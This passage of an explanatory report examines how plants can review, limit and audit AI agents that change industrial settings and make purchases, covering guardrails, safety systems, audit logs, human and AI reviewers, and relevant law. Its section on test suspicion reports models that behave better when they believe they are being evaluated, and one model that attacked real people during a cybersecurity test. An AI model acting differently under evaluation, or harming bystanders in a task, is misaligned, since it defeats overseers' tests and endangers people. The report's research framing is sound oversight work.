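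Changes can also escape review because each is small. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) calls this creeping change, an unplanned accumulation of small, gradual changes that can add up to a significant one. Conventional hazard studies may not detect it. Suppose an agent may change a conveyor's speed by up to 2% without review, and it does so once a month. After a year, the conveyor runs 27% faster:

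1.02¹² ≈ 1.27

Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so each case now hits the stop at the end of the line with 61% more energy. Nobody has checked whether the stop can withstand the harder impact.

A plant can prevent this by measuring each change from the last speed that engineers reviewed. With a total limit of 5%, the third increase would trigger a review. A limit on speed alone doesn't catch combinations of small changes, such as a slightly faster conveyor, a slightly heavier case and a slightly softer stop. The Energy Institute's method uses keywords to help people look for such combinations, including changes in staffing and organisation. An agent could help by listing everything that has changed on a machine since its last full review, which is tedious work for a person.

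People make many of these changes without AI. Primatech, a safety consultancy, lists spare parts that are similar but not identical, temporary fixes that become permanent, and safety interlocks that someone bypasses during troubleshooting and never restores. IChemE's *Key lessons from incidents relating to creeping changes* (2019) describes how staff ignore such changes or accept them as normal.

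AIChE (2023), the American chemical engineers' institute, describes an accident that began with a change the plant never documented. More than ten years before the accident, the facility sent a waste stream to a tank in its amine recovery unit instead of the disposal system built for it. Flammable liquid collected on top of the amine. Some operators knew about the hazard because they occasionally drained the liquid. The vapour eventually ignited, and the explosion threw the tank's five-ton steel roof more than 55 metres. The roof narrowly missed a pressurised sphere of butane. An agent working from that plant's drawings would have had no reason to expect flammable liquid in the tank.

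### When a digital twin is valid evidence

Simulation is the cheapest way to test the press at 230 bar. A digital twin can show whether the stronger steel will split or the press frame will bend too far, but it won't show a weak hose unless someone has modelled the hoses.

A twin is valid evidence for a question only if it includes whatever could change the answer and engineers have compared its predictions with real measurements that they didn't use to build it. Suppose a twin predicted the thickness of panels made from the old steel to within 2% at 180, 190 and 200 bar. Its prediction for the old steel at 195 bar would be good evidence, but its prediction for a new steel at 230 bar would be much weaker evidence, because both the material and the pressure are outside the range of the comparisons.

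The twin's error also has to be small compared with the expected benefit. If its output predictions are typically wrong by 3%, a predicted gain of 2% could easily be a loss. The predicted gain may be more accurate than this suggests if the twin makes similar errors before and after the change, because they then partly cancel. Engineers can check this by using the twin to predict the results of past changes from the data available before each one.

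Running more simulations doesn't correct a faulty model. If 300 random runs produce no jam, the jam rate in the simulation is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce at least one jam in about 95% of such tests:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The real line could still jam every day for a reason that the digital twin omits. Another 10,000 runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct for the omission.

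CISA describes a sequence of increasingly realistic tests for AI systems themselves. Operators begin on equipment set aside for testing, where simple simulations let them correct mistakes quickly. They then use more realistic systems that are still separate from production, including some with real hardware connected to the simulation. For example, connecting a real controller to a virtual press might show that the AI's commands arrive too late. The system should move into production for further tests only after enough of this testing, and CISA leaves operators to judge how much is enough.

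### Fixed limits and trials on one press

Unlike a simulation, a guardrail doesn't need to predict anything. A program between the agent and the controller could reject every pressure above 210 bar. It would block the request for 230 bar whether the agent had misread a drawing, made some other mistake or followed a malicious instruction. Engineers could raise the limit after a review.

A guardrail can't stop a bad decision that falls within its limits. At 205 bar, a worn die might damage every panel, and the program would let the agent continue. Budget caps have the same weakness, as the order for surplus presses showed. The plant can add limits on how often the agent acts and on combinations of settings, but an engineer has to think of each problem first.

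Trying the change on one press can reveal problems that nobody thought of, while limiting them to that press. Suppose 2% of panels normally have faults and the new pressure raises this to 4%. If the trial press and an unchanged press each make 1,000 panels, engineers would expect about 40 faulty panels from the trial press and 20 from the other, which is probably a large enough difference to notice. Engineers should decide beforehand what result would end the trial, because they may be tempted to continue when the new model is already late.

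Rare failures are much harder to detect. If the higher pressure bursts a hose on each press once in every 1,000 days of operation, a 20-day trial on one press has only a 2% chance of showing it. Once all ten presses run at that pressure, the plant could expect a burst about every 100 days. A trial on one press can also miss problems that arise only when all ten change, such as a transformer overloaded by their combined extra power use. A complete retooling may leave no unchanged line for comparison.

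### A safety system the agent cannot change

An independent safety system is the last technical check before an accident. It has its own sensors and logic, and it can shut down equipment without the normal controller. On the press, a separate pressure switch could cut power to the pump at 220 bar, even if the agent had sent the wrong setting and the controller had applied it.

The safety system is independent only if the agent can't change its trip point. In this example, the press can't run at 230 bar until someone raises the trip point, so the proposal is also a request to alter the safety system, which alone is a good reason for a full review.

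Safety systems can fail too, and the fault often stays hidden until someone tests the system or needs it. If hidden faults occur at a rate of *λ* a year and technicians test the system every *T* years, the share of time it is out of action is about

*U* = *λT*/2

If such a fault occurs once every 50 years and the system is tested yearly, the system is unavailable about 1% of the time. A scheduling agent could raise this to 3% by postponing the test until the third year, even without access to the safety system.

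An agent can also raise the risk of an accident by causing dangerous conditions more often. Suppose the pressure reaches a dangerous level once in ten years when people choose the settings. If the safety system is tested yearly, this should coincide with a hidden fault in that system about once in 1,000 years. If an agent's settings cause dangerous pressure once every two years, the two should coincide once in a little over 200 years, even with the same safety system.

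The pressure switch also doesn't prevent faulty panels, unnecessary purchases or wear that its sensors don't measure. Even a correct shutdown interrupts production, and in some chemical plants restarting is dangerous.

### Official guidance on language models and safety

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA, Australia's cyber agency and seven partners warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and that a model can invent a plausible but false answer.

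Under this advice, a language model could draft the request to run a press at 230 bar, but it shouldn't decide that the hoses are strong enough. The boundary is less clear in purchasing, because an agent that replaces a steel valve with a brass one has made a safety decision. A plant would have to identify safety-related parts in its purchasing records before it could apply the advice.

Language models have become much more capable in the year since, so reliability may be less of a concern for some tasks. Better answers don't remove the agencies' other concerns, which are that AI decisions can be hard to trace, that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment, and that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing.

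CISA is more cautious about AI that directly influences control than about AI that only makes recommendations, because a problem can escalate before operators notice. Where AI updates the control logic itself, CISA wants points at which a person can intervene, for example when a reading from a separate sensor crosses a safety threshold. It also advises operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation if the AI performs badly, and to plan how to bypass or replace it. It recommends contracts that let the operator switch off AI features in purchased equipment.

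These measures are sensible, and a plant could adopt most of them with its existing safety procedures. But the guidance is voluntary and contains no evidence that plants following it have fewer accidents.

### When an agent suspects a test

Besides simulating equipment, a plant has to test the agent itself, perhaps by letting it run a virtual factory for a month and counting how often it tries to get around a limit. This test may mislead if the agent behaves differently when it suspects that the factory isn't real. Simulating a press at 230 bar doesn't have this problem, because the simulated press behaves the same way whatever the agent believes.

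AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The model could have considered this and still behaved as usual.

A model that changes its behaviour when it recognises a test could behave better or worse than in real use, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. There is some evidence of models behaving better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice told two models that their task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without this message and 7% with it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from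 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and the result comes from a single artificial environment.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted the rate substantially in the other. The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's message also hinted at the purpose of the test. A plant's virtual factory could therefore make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

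A small calculation shows how misleading a good result could be. Suppose an agent breaks a limit in 5% of runs when it believes the plant is real, but never when it suspects a test. In 100 realistic runs that it believed were real, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing no violation. If it suspects a test in 96% of the runs, the chance of a clean result is 82%:

(1 − 0.04 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

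Engineers might then approve an agent that will break limits regularly in the real plant.

Bad behaviour in a simulation deserves more weight than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation. An agent that has spent weeks in a digital twin could likewise mistake the real presses for simulated ones when engineers connect it to them, especially if the two look identical to it.

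A more realistic test would give the agent live plant data and record its proposals without carrying them out. The agent may still notice that its commands have no effect. Guardrails and safety switches block a dangerous setting whatever the agent believes, so a plant should rely on them more than on a clean test record.

### When a review is worth the delay

Suppose a full review delays a change by three days, and each day costs $20,000 in lost production. The review pays for itself if the losses it prevents exceed the $60,000 delay:

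*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the share of changes that would cause a serious loss, *d* is the share of those that the review catches, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of the review. If the review catches half of the changes that would each cause a $5 million loss, it pays when

*p* > 60,000 / (0.5 × 5,000,000) = 2.4%

A plant may not know whether more than 2.4% of its changes are harmful. Even if 2.4% were, it would have a 9% chance of making 100 similar changes without a disaster. Records of changes that engineers designed may also be a poor guide to the changes an agent proposes.

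Companies often require approval for changes above a certain price, but the calculation shows why price alone is a bad test of which changes need review. The table compares three hypothetical changes, again assuming that a review catches half of the harmful ones.

| Change | Price | Cost of review | Loss if wrong | Review pays if the harmful share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering standard steel that the mill will take back for a fee | $400,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | Never pays |
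| Fitting a brass valve instead of a steel one | $500 | $60,000 | $5 million | 2.4% |
| Scrapping a set of old dies | $0 | $500 | $900,000 | 0.11% |

An approval limit of $100,000 would send only the steel order to review, the one change for which review can't be worth its cost. The valve is cheap but could destroy equipment. Scrapping the dies costs nothing but is nearly impossible to reverse once they have been melted down. A three-day wait would take up only some of an engineer's time, because production doesn't depend on scrapping them.

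A plant should therefore set its approval thresholds by how easily a change can be undone, as well as by price. It could let an agent change a press setting without review if the plant can restore the old setting within a shift, nobody could get hurt and someone would notice a bad result in time. A change that the plant can't undo would need approval however little it costs. Price still matters for large orders, since a cancellation fee of even a small percentage on €20 million of presses is a lot of money.

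A decision can become harder to reverse after it is made. An order for presses may be cheap to cancel until the manufacturer starts cutting steel. If the contract allows free cancellation for five days, the agent can place the order immediately and engineers can review it in that time, which avoids most of the cost of delay. This only works if someone is responsible for cancelling the order when the review isn't finished on time.

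### Reviews that take too long

Slow review can make a plant less safe. A leaking hose keeps leaking during a three-day review of its replacement. Staff may also avoid the procedure by calling a change temporary or a new part a replacement in kind. The trade magazine ISHN warns that paper forms significantly slow management of change and can lead to catastrophic errors. Urgent repairs need a faster route, with an engineer's immediate approval, an expiry date and a full review afterwards.

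A less thorough review may also be better value. Suppose a half-day review costs $10,000 and catches 40% of the $5 million mistakes, while the three-day review catches half. The half-day review saves more than it costs if more than 0.5% of changes are harmful. If 1% are harmful, it saves an average of $10,000 per change after its cost, while the three-day review loses $35,000. The three-day review is better only if more than 10% of changes are harmful. A plant could use the half-day review for most changes and send suspicious ones to the full team.

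Agents can cause delays by proposing more changes. Suppose a team can complete *μ* reviews a day and receives *λ* requests a day. In a basic queueing model, where requests arrive at random and review times vary, each request waits an average of 1/(*μ* − *λ*) days for a decision. If the team can complete ten reviews a day, the average wait is half a day when eight requests arrive daily, two days when 9.5 arrive and five days when 9.8 arrive. At $20,000 a day, a five-day wait costs $100,000, which raises the break-even share for the full review from 2.4% to 4%.

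The team could keep up by spending less time on each request, but it would then catch fewer mistakes. If the share it catches falls from 50% to 10%, a review that still takes three days is worth doing only when more than 12% of changes are harmful. A better option is to limit how many requests an agent may submit, or to make it combine related changes into one request. Agents can also shorten the wait by finding the right drawings and filling in the forms, because requests may spend much of a three-day review in someone's inbox.

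## Auditing decisions after they take effect

Some bad changes will pass any review, and a plant may discover them only once the equipment is running. An audit can then establish what went wrong, how often similar mistakes happen and how well reviewers catch them. The audit depends on the decision record, a stored account of what an agent saw, what it was told and permitted to do, and what it did.

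### Reconstructing one purchase

Suppose that in March an agent bought a €48,000 hydraulic pump for a press. The pump arrived in June, and the press has run too slowly ever since. To find out why, an auditor needs eight pieces of information.

| Information | In this case |
|---|---|
| Data the agent saw | A parts list that gives the required flow as 160 litres a minute, and two quotations, all as they stood in March |
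| Instructions | Replace the worn pump before the summer, at the best value |
| Model version | The exact version and settings, including any other model that answered in its place |
| Tools called | A parts search, two requests for quotations and a purchase order, with the details sent and the results returned |
| Options rejected | A 180-litre pump for €55,000 |
| Permission used | A rule that allows orders up to €50,000 without approval, in the version then in force |
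| Approver | Nobody, because the price was below the limit |
| Physical result | A 160-litre pump on a press that has needed 180 litres since a modification two years ago |

An ordinary purchasing system may keep the order but overwrite the parts list at the next update, so the record needs its own copy of the data. The record should also show where each value came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, recommends linking the source of each value in a tool call to the result and to later decisions that used it. The auditor could then trace the 160-litre figure from the purchase order back to the parts list.

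An agent shouldn't write the record used to audit its own decisions. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a design in which a separate service checks each tool call against the company's rules and allows it, denies it or requires a person's approval. The service stores the call, the result of every rule, the version of the rules and a unique number that matches the request to its record.

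Agents' standard logs often contain less than this. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, tried to reconstruct decisions from the log formats of six widely used agent systems. The reconstructions were 42.9% to 85.7% complete, and none of the six formats fully recorded the agent's reasoning. The study is a small pilot with one worked example per system, so the exact percentages may not hold for logs from real use.

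Records must also show whether an agent chose not to act or was unable to, and why, because each case has a different remedy. If no order for pump seals appears in April, the agent may have judged that stock was sufficient, or its call to the model may have failed, as some did in Amar's supply chain game. A guardrail may also have blocked the order, or it may still be waiting for approval.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

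If the auditor asks the agent why it chose the smaller pump, the language model will compose a fluent answer after the fact. That answer may not describe the computation that led to the order.

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, though researchers disagree about how much better. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that models reason in their internal activity, not in the text they write. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how models' written thinking diverges from their answers. But the evaluation group METR argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is not fully faithful, and models that cheated in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* usually wrote down a rationale. An auditor should therefore investigate any suspicious reasoning, but treat its absence as only weak evidence that the decision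 was sound.

### Tracing, rerunning and inspecting

To trace the fault, an auditor starts from the slow press and works backwards. The pump matches the order, and the order matches the parts list, which is two years out of date. The auditor might stop there and blame whoever forgot to update the list. But the pump with enough flow also cost more than the agent could spend without approval, and tracing alone can't show whether the agent chose the wrong pump because of the outdated list, the spending limit or both.

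Rerunning the case can. Engineers give the same agent the March data 100 times, in a copy of the purchasing system that sends nothing to suppliers. Then they change one thing at a time. The results might look like this:

| Data and limits | Runs in which the agent orders the 160-litre pump |
|---|---|
| As they were in March | 92 of 100 |
| Correct flow in the parts list | 70 of 100 |
| Correct flow, and a limit of €60,000 | 3 of 100 |

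In this invented case, correcting the parts list would not have been enough, because the agent usually chose an inadequate pump it could buy without approval over a suitable one that needed it. If the agent had explained its choice as "best value for the required flow", the auditor would have missed this pattern.

A single rerun would be of little use, because Long and colleagues found that agents' orders vary even when demand and stock are identical. With 100 runs, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Runs with nothing changed are also needed for comparison, because an agent sometimes avoids a mistake on a second attempt without any help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) allows for this when testing proposed corrections to failed runs. The researchers restore the situation just before one step, replace the agent's action and let the agent continue,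 repeating this five times. They also replay the original action five times, and count only the difference in success between the two sets. Reruns are impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model, so a company should do them soon after it finds a problem.

Neither method helps if all the records contain the same error, so somebody also has to look at the equipment. The auditor should choose 50 items from the purchase records and look for them on the factory floor, to find any that never arrived or don't match their descriptions. The auditor should also choose 50 items on the floor and look for their records. This reveals changes that nobody documented, such as the bypass pipe at Flixborough, which the first search would have missed.

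### What a clean sample proves

Auditors can't investigate every decision this thoroughly, so they review a random sample. If a share *p* of decisions contain a serious error, the chance that *n* reviews find none is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Suppose a company's agents make 10 million decisions a year, and auditors review 30,000 of them without finding a serious error. The 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is about 3/30,000, or 0.01%, so there could be anywhere from zero to 1,000 serious errors a year. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. Lowering the bound to 100 errors would take 300,000 reviews and about 30 people.

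The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error they see. If they catch only a share *d* of those errors, the bound rises to 3/(*nd*). With *d* at 40%, the same 30,000 clean reviews are consistent with up to 2,500 serious errors.

The bound covers only the decisions from which the auditors drew the sample. If they review only expensive orders, they learn nothing about cheap ones, such as an order for a brass valve in an ammonia pipe. A bound based on decisions made before a model update may not hold afterwards. A company can use its reviewers' time better if it sorts decisions by how hard they are to undo. If 20,000 of the 10 million decisions are practically irreversible, reviewers can read all of those in about 3,300 hours and spend the remaining 1,700 hours on a random sample of the rest.

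### When people override software

Companies can tell from experience whether reviewers improve decisions, because their staff have overridden forecasting and ordering software for years. The results are mixed, and many show that the overrides made decisions worse on average.

At a chain that sells replacement car parts, merchants who could override a data-driven tool reduced profitability by an average of 5.77%, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*. Their overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones.

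FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, by researchers who studied stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer, reports that managers overrode 48% of the software's recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, the override was probably a mistake, which is about four in five overrides. Managers did better with new parts, which have little sales history, and with parts whose demand was volatile. Some of the mistakes came from pressure by independent store owners, who wanted to hold less stock, rather than from poor judgement. Reductions made up 37% of the overrides for their stores, compared with 7% for company-owned stores.

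At a European grocer, planners changed about 5% of 30 million AI forecasts, and only half of the changes made the forecast more accurate, according to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*. When planners had information the system lacked, such as news of a local event, the chance of an improvement rose to more than 70%. The underlying study, *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022), found that large increases were common but often wrong, while large reductions were rarer and more accurate.

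Staff can also make mistakes when they reduce orders. When a shelf is empty, sales fall because there is nothing to sell, and staff may mistake this for low demand. They then order less than the system proposes and run out again. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* finds that blocking this kind of override would reduce shortages while adding a reasonable amount of extra stock.

Warehouse workers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, deviated from packing instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing overall. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* attributes some of these deviations to workers having better information than the algorithm, and others to instructions that were hard to follow. The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted when a worker would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions in advance. In a randomised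 experiment, the new algorithm cut packing time by 4.5% on the packages it targeted.

These studies differ on whether people help more when uncertainty is high. An article in FM magazine reported that managers helped when demand was volatile. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) found in a retail field experiment that people added most to long-range forecasts with low uncertainty and least to short-range forecasts with high uncertainty. The tasks were different, so a plant would have to measure where its own planners help.

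*Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning* (Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg, 2025) is the most relevant study for industrial purchasing. It used four years of orders from a manufacturer of materials-handling equipment to train a program to predict which recommended orders a planner would improve. With these predictions, the company could automate about 84% of recommendations and retain three times more of the planners' improvements than if it had chosen the automated orders at random. Each order that skips the planner leaves the program with less to learn from, so the researchers included the value of learning from planners when they decided how much to automate.

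Planners may also treat an AI system differently from older software. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was switching to AI forecasts. Managers made larger corrections after errors from the AI system than after similar errors from the conventional one. None of this research covers machine purchases, which a planner may make only once in several years and so has little chance to learn from.

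### People checking agents

Experiments with agents test a slightly different skill, which is noticing problems in work that looks finished. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agents' requests in email, document and procurement tasks. Half of the 960 requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way a reviewer could see only from earlier steps. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asks to send a report to the right auditor, but the file contains the raw invoice data.

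| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, although reviewers took about twice as long. The summary's extra benefit is less certain, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the summary, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

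Programmers did no better in Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). The researchers gave 36 people a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Skilled programmers caught more defects than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

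A visible failure made people more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds in factories, a planner who has just dealt with a bad order will be alert for the next decision but perhaps not for the one after.

People can also set their own rules in advance, but this may not help. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The share of these seven actions that participants blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among those who wrote standing rules than among those who decided on each action individually. The rule writers had mostly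 told the system to ask them each time, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

Outside the laboratory, many users don't check an agent's actions at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Lapses in the user's review contributed to the mishandling in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval.

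A buyer who knows the plant's presses may catch more errors than a volunteer with no stake in the outcome, or fewer after 200 routine approvals. A company can measure how well its reviewers do by planting known errors in agents' work and counting how many they catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this technique. If the reviewers find 20 of 50 planted errors, the company can use 40% as *d* in the sampling formula. It must remove the orders containing planted errors before any reach a supplier.

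### Separating the buyer from the payer

Finance departments separate duties instead of relying on one careful reviewer, so the person who orders goods can't also confirm their delivery or pay for them. A buyer who wants to pay a fictitious supplier needs help from at least one colleague. The separation also catches honest mistakes, because each person works from different evidence.

Suppose a plant orders 40 hydraulic hoses, and the supplier delivers 30 but sends an invoice for 40. A worker at the loading dock counts the boxes and records 30. The payments clerk compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, sees that the numbers don't match, and withholds payment.

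Now suppose one agent places the order, records the delivery and approves the invoice. It takes the delivery figure from the supplier's note, which says 40. All three documents match, and the plant pays for ten hoses that never arrived. Even if the agent is honest, comparing the documents can't reveal the shortage, because none of the figures comes from anyone who saw the hoses. If the same agent can also edit suppliers' bank details, a forged email could be enough to redirect the payment.

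As a rough example, if 1% of orders contain an error, the dock worker catches 90% of the errors and the clerk catches half of the rest, then 0.05% of orders get through with an error. An agent that misreads an order the same way at every stage removes both checks, so the full 1% get through, 20 times as many.

Giving the three jobs to three agents restores the separation only if the agents have different permissions and rely on different evidence. The delivery record should come from a person, a scanner or a scale, and the agent that makes payments shouldn't be able to change it. The company also has to look at who supervises the agents, because a planner who accepts requests from all three on the same screen holds all three jobs.

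Splitting up the work takes more resources, so a small plant may be tempted to let one agent do everything. Splitting it also wouldn't have caught the problem with the €48,000 pump, because the pump matched its order.

### A second AI as auditor

An AI auditor can read far more decisions than people can. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million yearly decisions contain a serious error. An AI auditor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would pass about 10,900 decisions to people, including 900 with serious errors. At ten minutes each, people would need about 1,800 hours to check them. At the same rate, people would need 5,000 hours to check a random sample of 30,000 decisions, which would contain about three serious errors.

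Current systems may not be this accurate. Hossain and colleagues also built an automatic monitor that tracks which data went into each file. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Diagnosing mistakes is harder. Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to find the decisive error in each of 62 failed runs at a simulated online retailer, where agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock. Each model could replace one action per run. Grok 4.7's replacements raised the agents' success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them.

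In that test, the models knew that the run had failed. Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they happened, without knowing the outcome. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but was the weakest live supervisor. An auditor who samples past decisions has the whole record, as in the first test, but no warning that anything is wrong, as in the second. So a company should test an AI auditor on a mixture of good and bad decisions, not only on known failures.

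Using several models may not remove the blind spots they share. All 13 models were unable to repair the same five of the 62 failures. If each model had an independent 30% chance of repairing any given failure, we would expect all 13 to miss fewer than one failure in common. This suggests shared blind spots but does not prove them, because some failures may be harder than others or impossible to repair with a single action.

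An auditor is most likely to miss a buying agent's mistake when both run on the same model, like the two agents in Project Vend, because both may misread a steel certificate in the same way. A model from another developer is less likely to make the same mistake. The auditor should also work from the original certificate and the recorded tool calls, because if it starts from the buying agent's summary, it will repeat the summary's errors.

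People still have to check the auditor. They can sample the decisions it passed, but this is slow, because even if they reviewed 30,000 and found no errors, the auditor could again have missed up to about 1,000. Planting errors and seeing whether the auditor catches them is quicker, provided the errors resemble those the buying agent makes. Engineers can copy errors found in earlier audits, such as an order for a pump with too little flow.

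## What the law requires of operators and suppliers

European and American law requires some checks on an agent's decisions, but it mostly regulates the change being made and the company making it, whether a person or a program proposed the change. An agent can therefore need a full safety review for one action and none for the next.

Suppose a plant makes resin in a reactor, a closed tank with a motor-driven stirrer. The tank holds 12,000 pounds of highly flammable solvent. One weekend, an agent moves a rush order forward, which delays the reactor's yearly inspection by a month. It also orders a new seal for the stirrer's shaft and raises the stirrer's speed from 60 to 90 revolutions a minute to finish each batch sooner.

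### Rescheduling the reactor

In the US, OSHA enforces *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule covers processes with at least a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. It also covers most processes with 10,000 pounds or more of a liquid that gives off enough vapour to ignite below 100°F, so it applies to this reactor.

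The rule requires management of change when the process's chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures change. Running one batch before another changes none of these if the operators follow the existing instructions for both, so most rescheduling needs no review. Skipping the wash between batches or making a larger batch than the instructions allow would be a change and would need one.

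The late inspection is a bigger problem because the rule separately requires inspections at intervals consistent with manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice. If the stirrer's manufacturer recommends yearly inspections and 13 months pass without one, the employer has probably broken the rule, even though nobody has altered the equipment. A scheduling program that treats inspections as movable jobs could cause this violation without access to the reactor.

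OSHA can inspect the plant's records, and employees and their representatives are entitled to the hazard analyses and other information the rule requires. The employer must audit its own compliance at least every three years and keep the last two reports. After a serious leak, it must start an investigation within 48 hours. But the rule dates from 1992 and doesn't require a record of the inputs an agent received or which model it ran on, so investigators would depend on whatever logs the employer chose to keep.

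The rule wouldn't normally cover a press shop. The shop would still have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, but it would have no comparable federal duty to review each change.

In the EU, the Seveso III Directive requires sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to have procedures for planning modifications. Authorities usually inspect the most hazardous of these sites every year and the others every three years.

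### Are scheduling and purchasing agents high-risk?

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to delay these duties. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later.

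An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and the duties for those systems begin on 2 December 2027. The list includes hiring, credit scoring and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It doesn't include production scheduling or purchasing.

The high-risk category includes AI that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. An agent that gave the night shift to the workers with the fastest batch times would probably be high-risk. The plant would then have to assign a competent person to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the workers that it is in use.

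The duties for products begin on 2 August 2028. They apply to AI that is a safety component of a product that an outside body must assess before sale, such as a pressure vessel, and to AI systems that are themselves such products. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or quality control, but provides that any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies as a safety component.

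These two provisions could conflict for an agent that a supplier sells as an optimiser but that can postpone a safety inspection. Even so, the high-risk rules would apply only if the agent were a component of a regulated product, and a program that writes schedules in the planning office is probably not part of the reactor. Most scheduling and purchasing agents should therefore fall outside those rules. This is less certain for an agent that can change the stirrer's speed.

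A plant that uses an agent outside the high-risk category still has to support its staff's understanding of AI, though it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level. High-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt from them until their design changes significantly. A supplier might replace an agent's underlying model several times a year, and it is unclear which replacements would count as significant design changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on high-risk classification, responsibility along the supply chain and substantial modification.

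### Ordering the seal

The seal needs no review if it is a replacement in kind, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as one that satisfies the design specification. The exemption depends on how complete the specification is. If the reactor's file gives the seal's diameter and pressure rating but omits the type of rubber, a seal could qualify even if the solvent attacks it. The employer must separately ensure that spare parts suit the process, so somebody should still check the rubber.

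The EU's new machinery law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), exempts spare safety components only if they replace identical components and come from the manufacturer of the original machine. If an agent bought a cheaper copy of an emergency stop from another supplier, the exemption would not apply.

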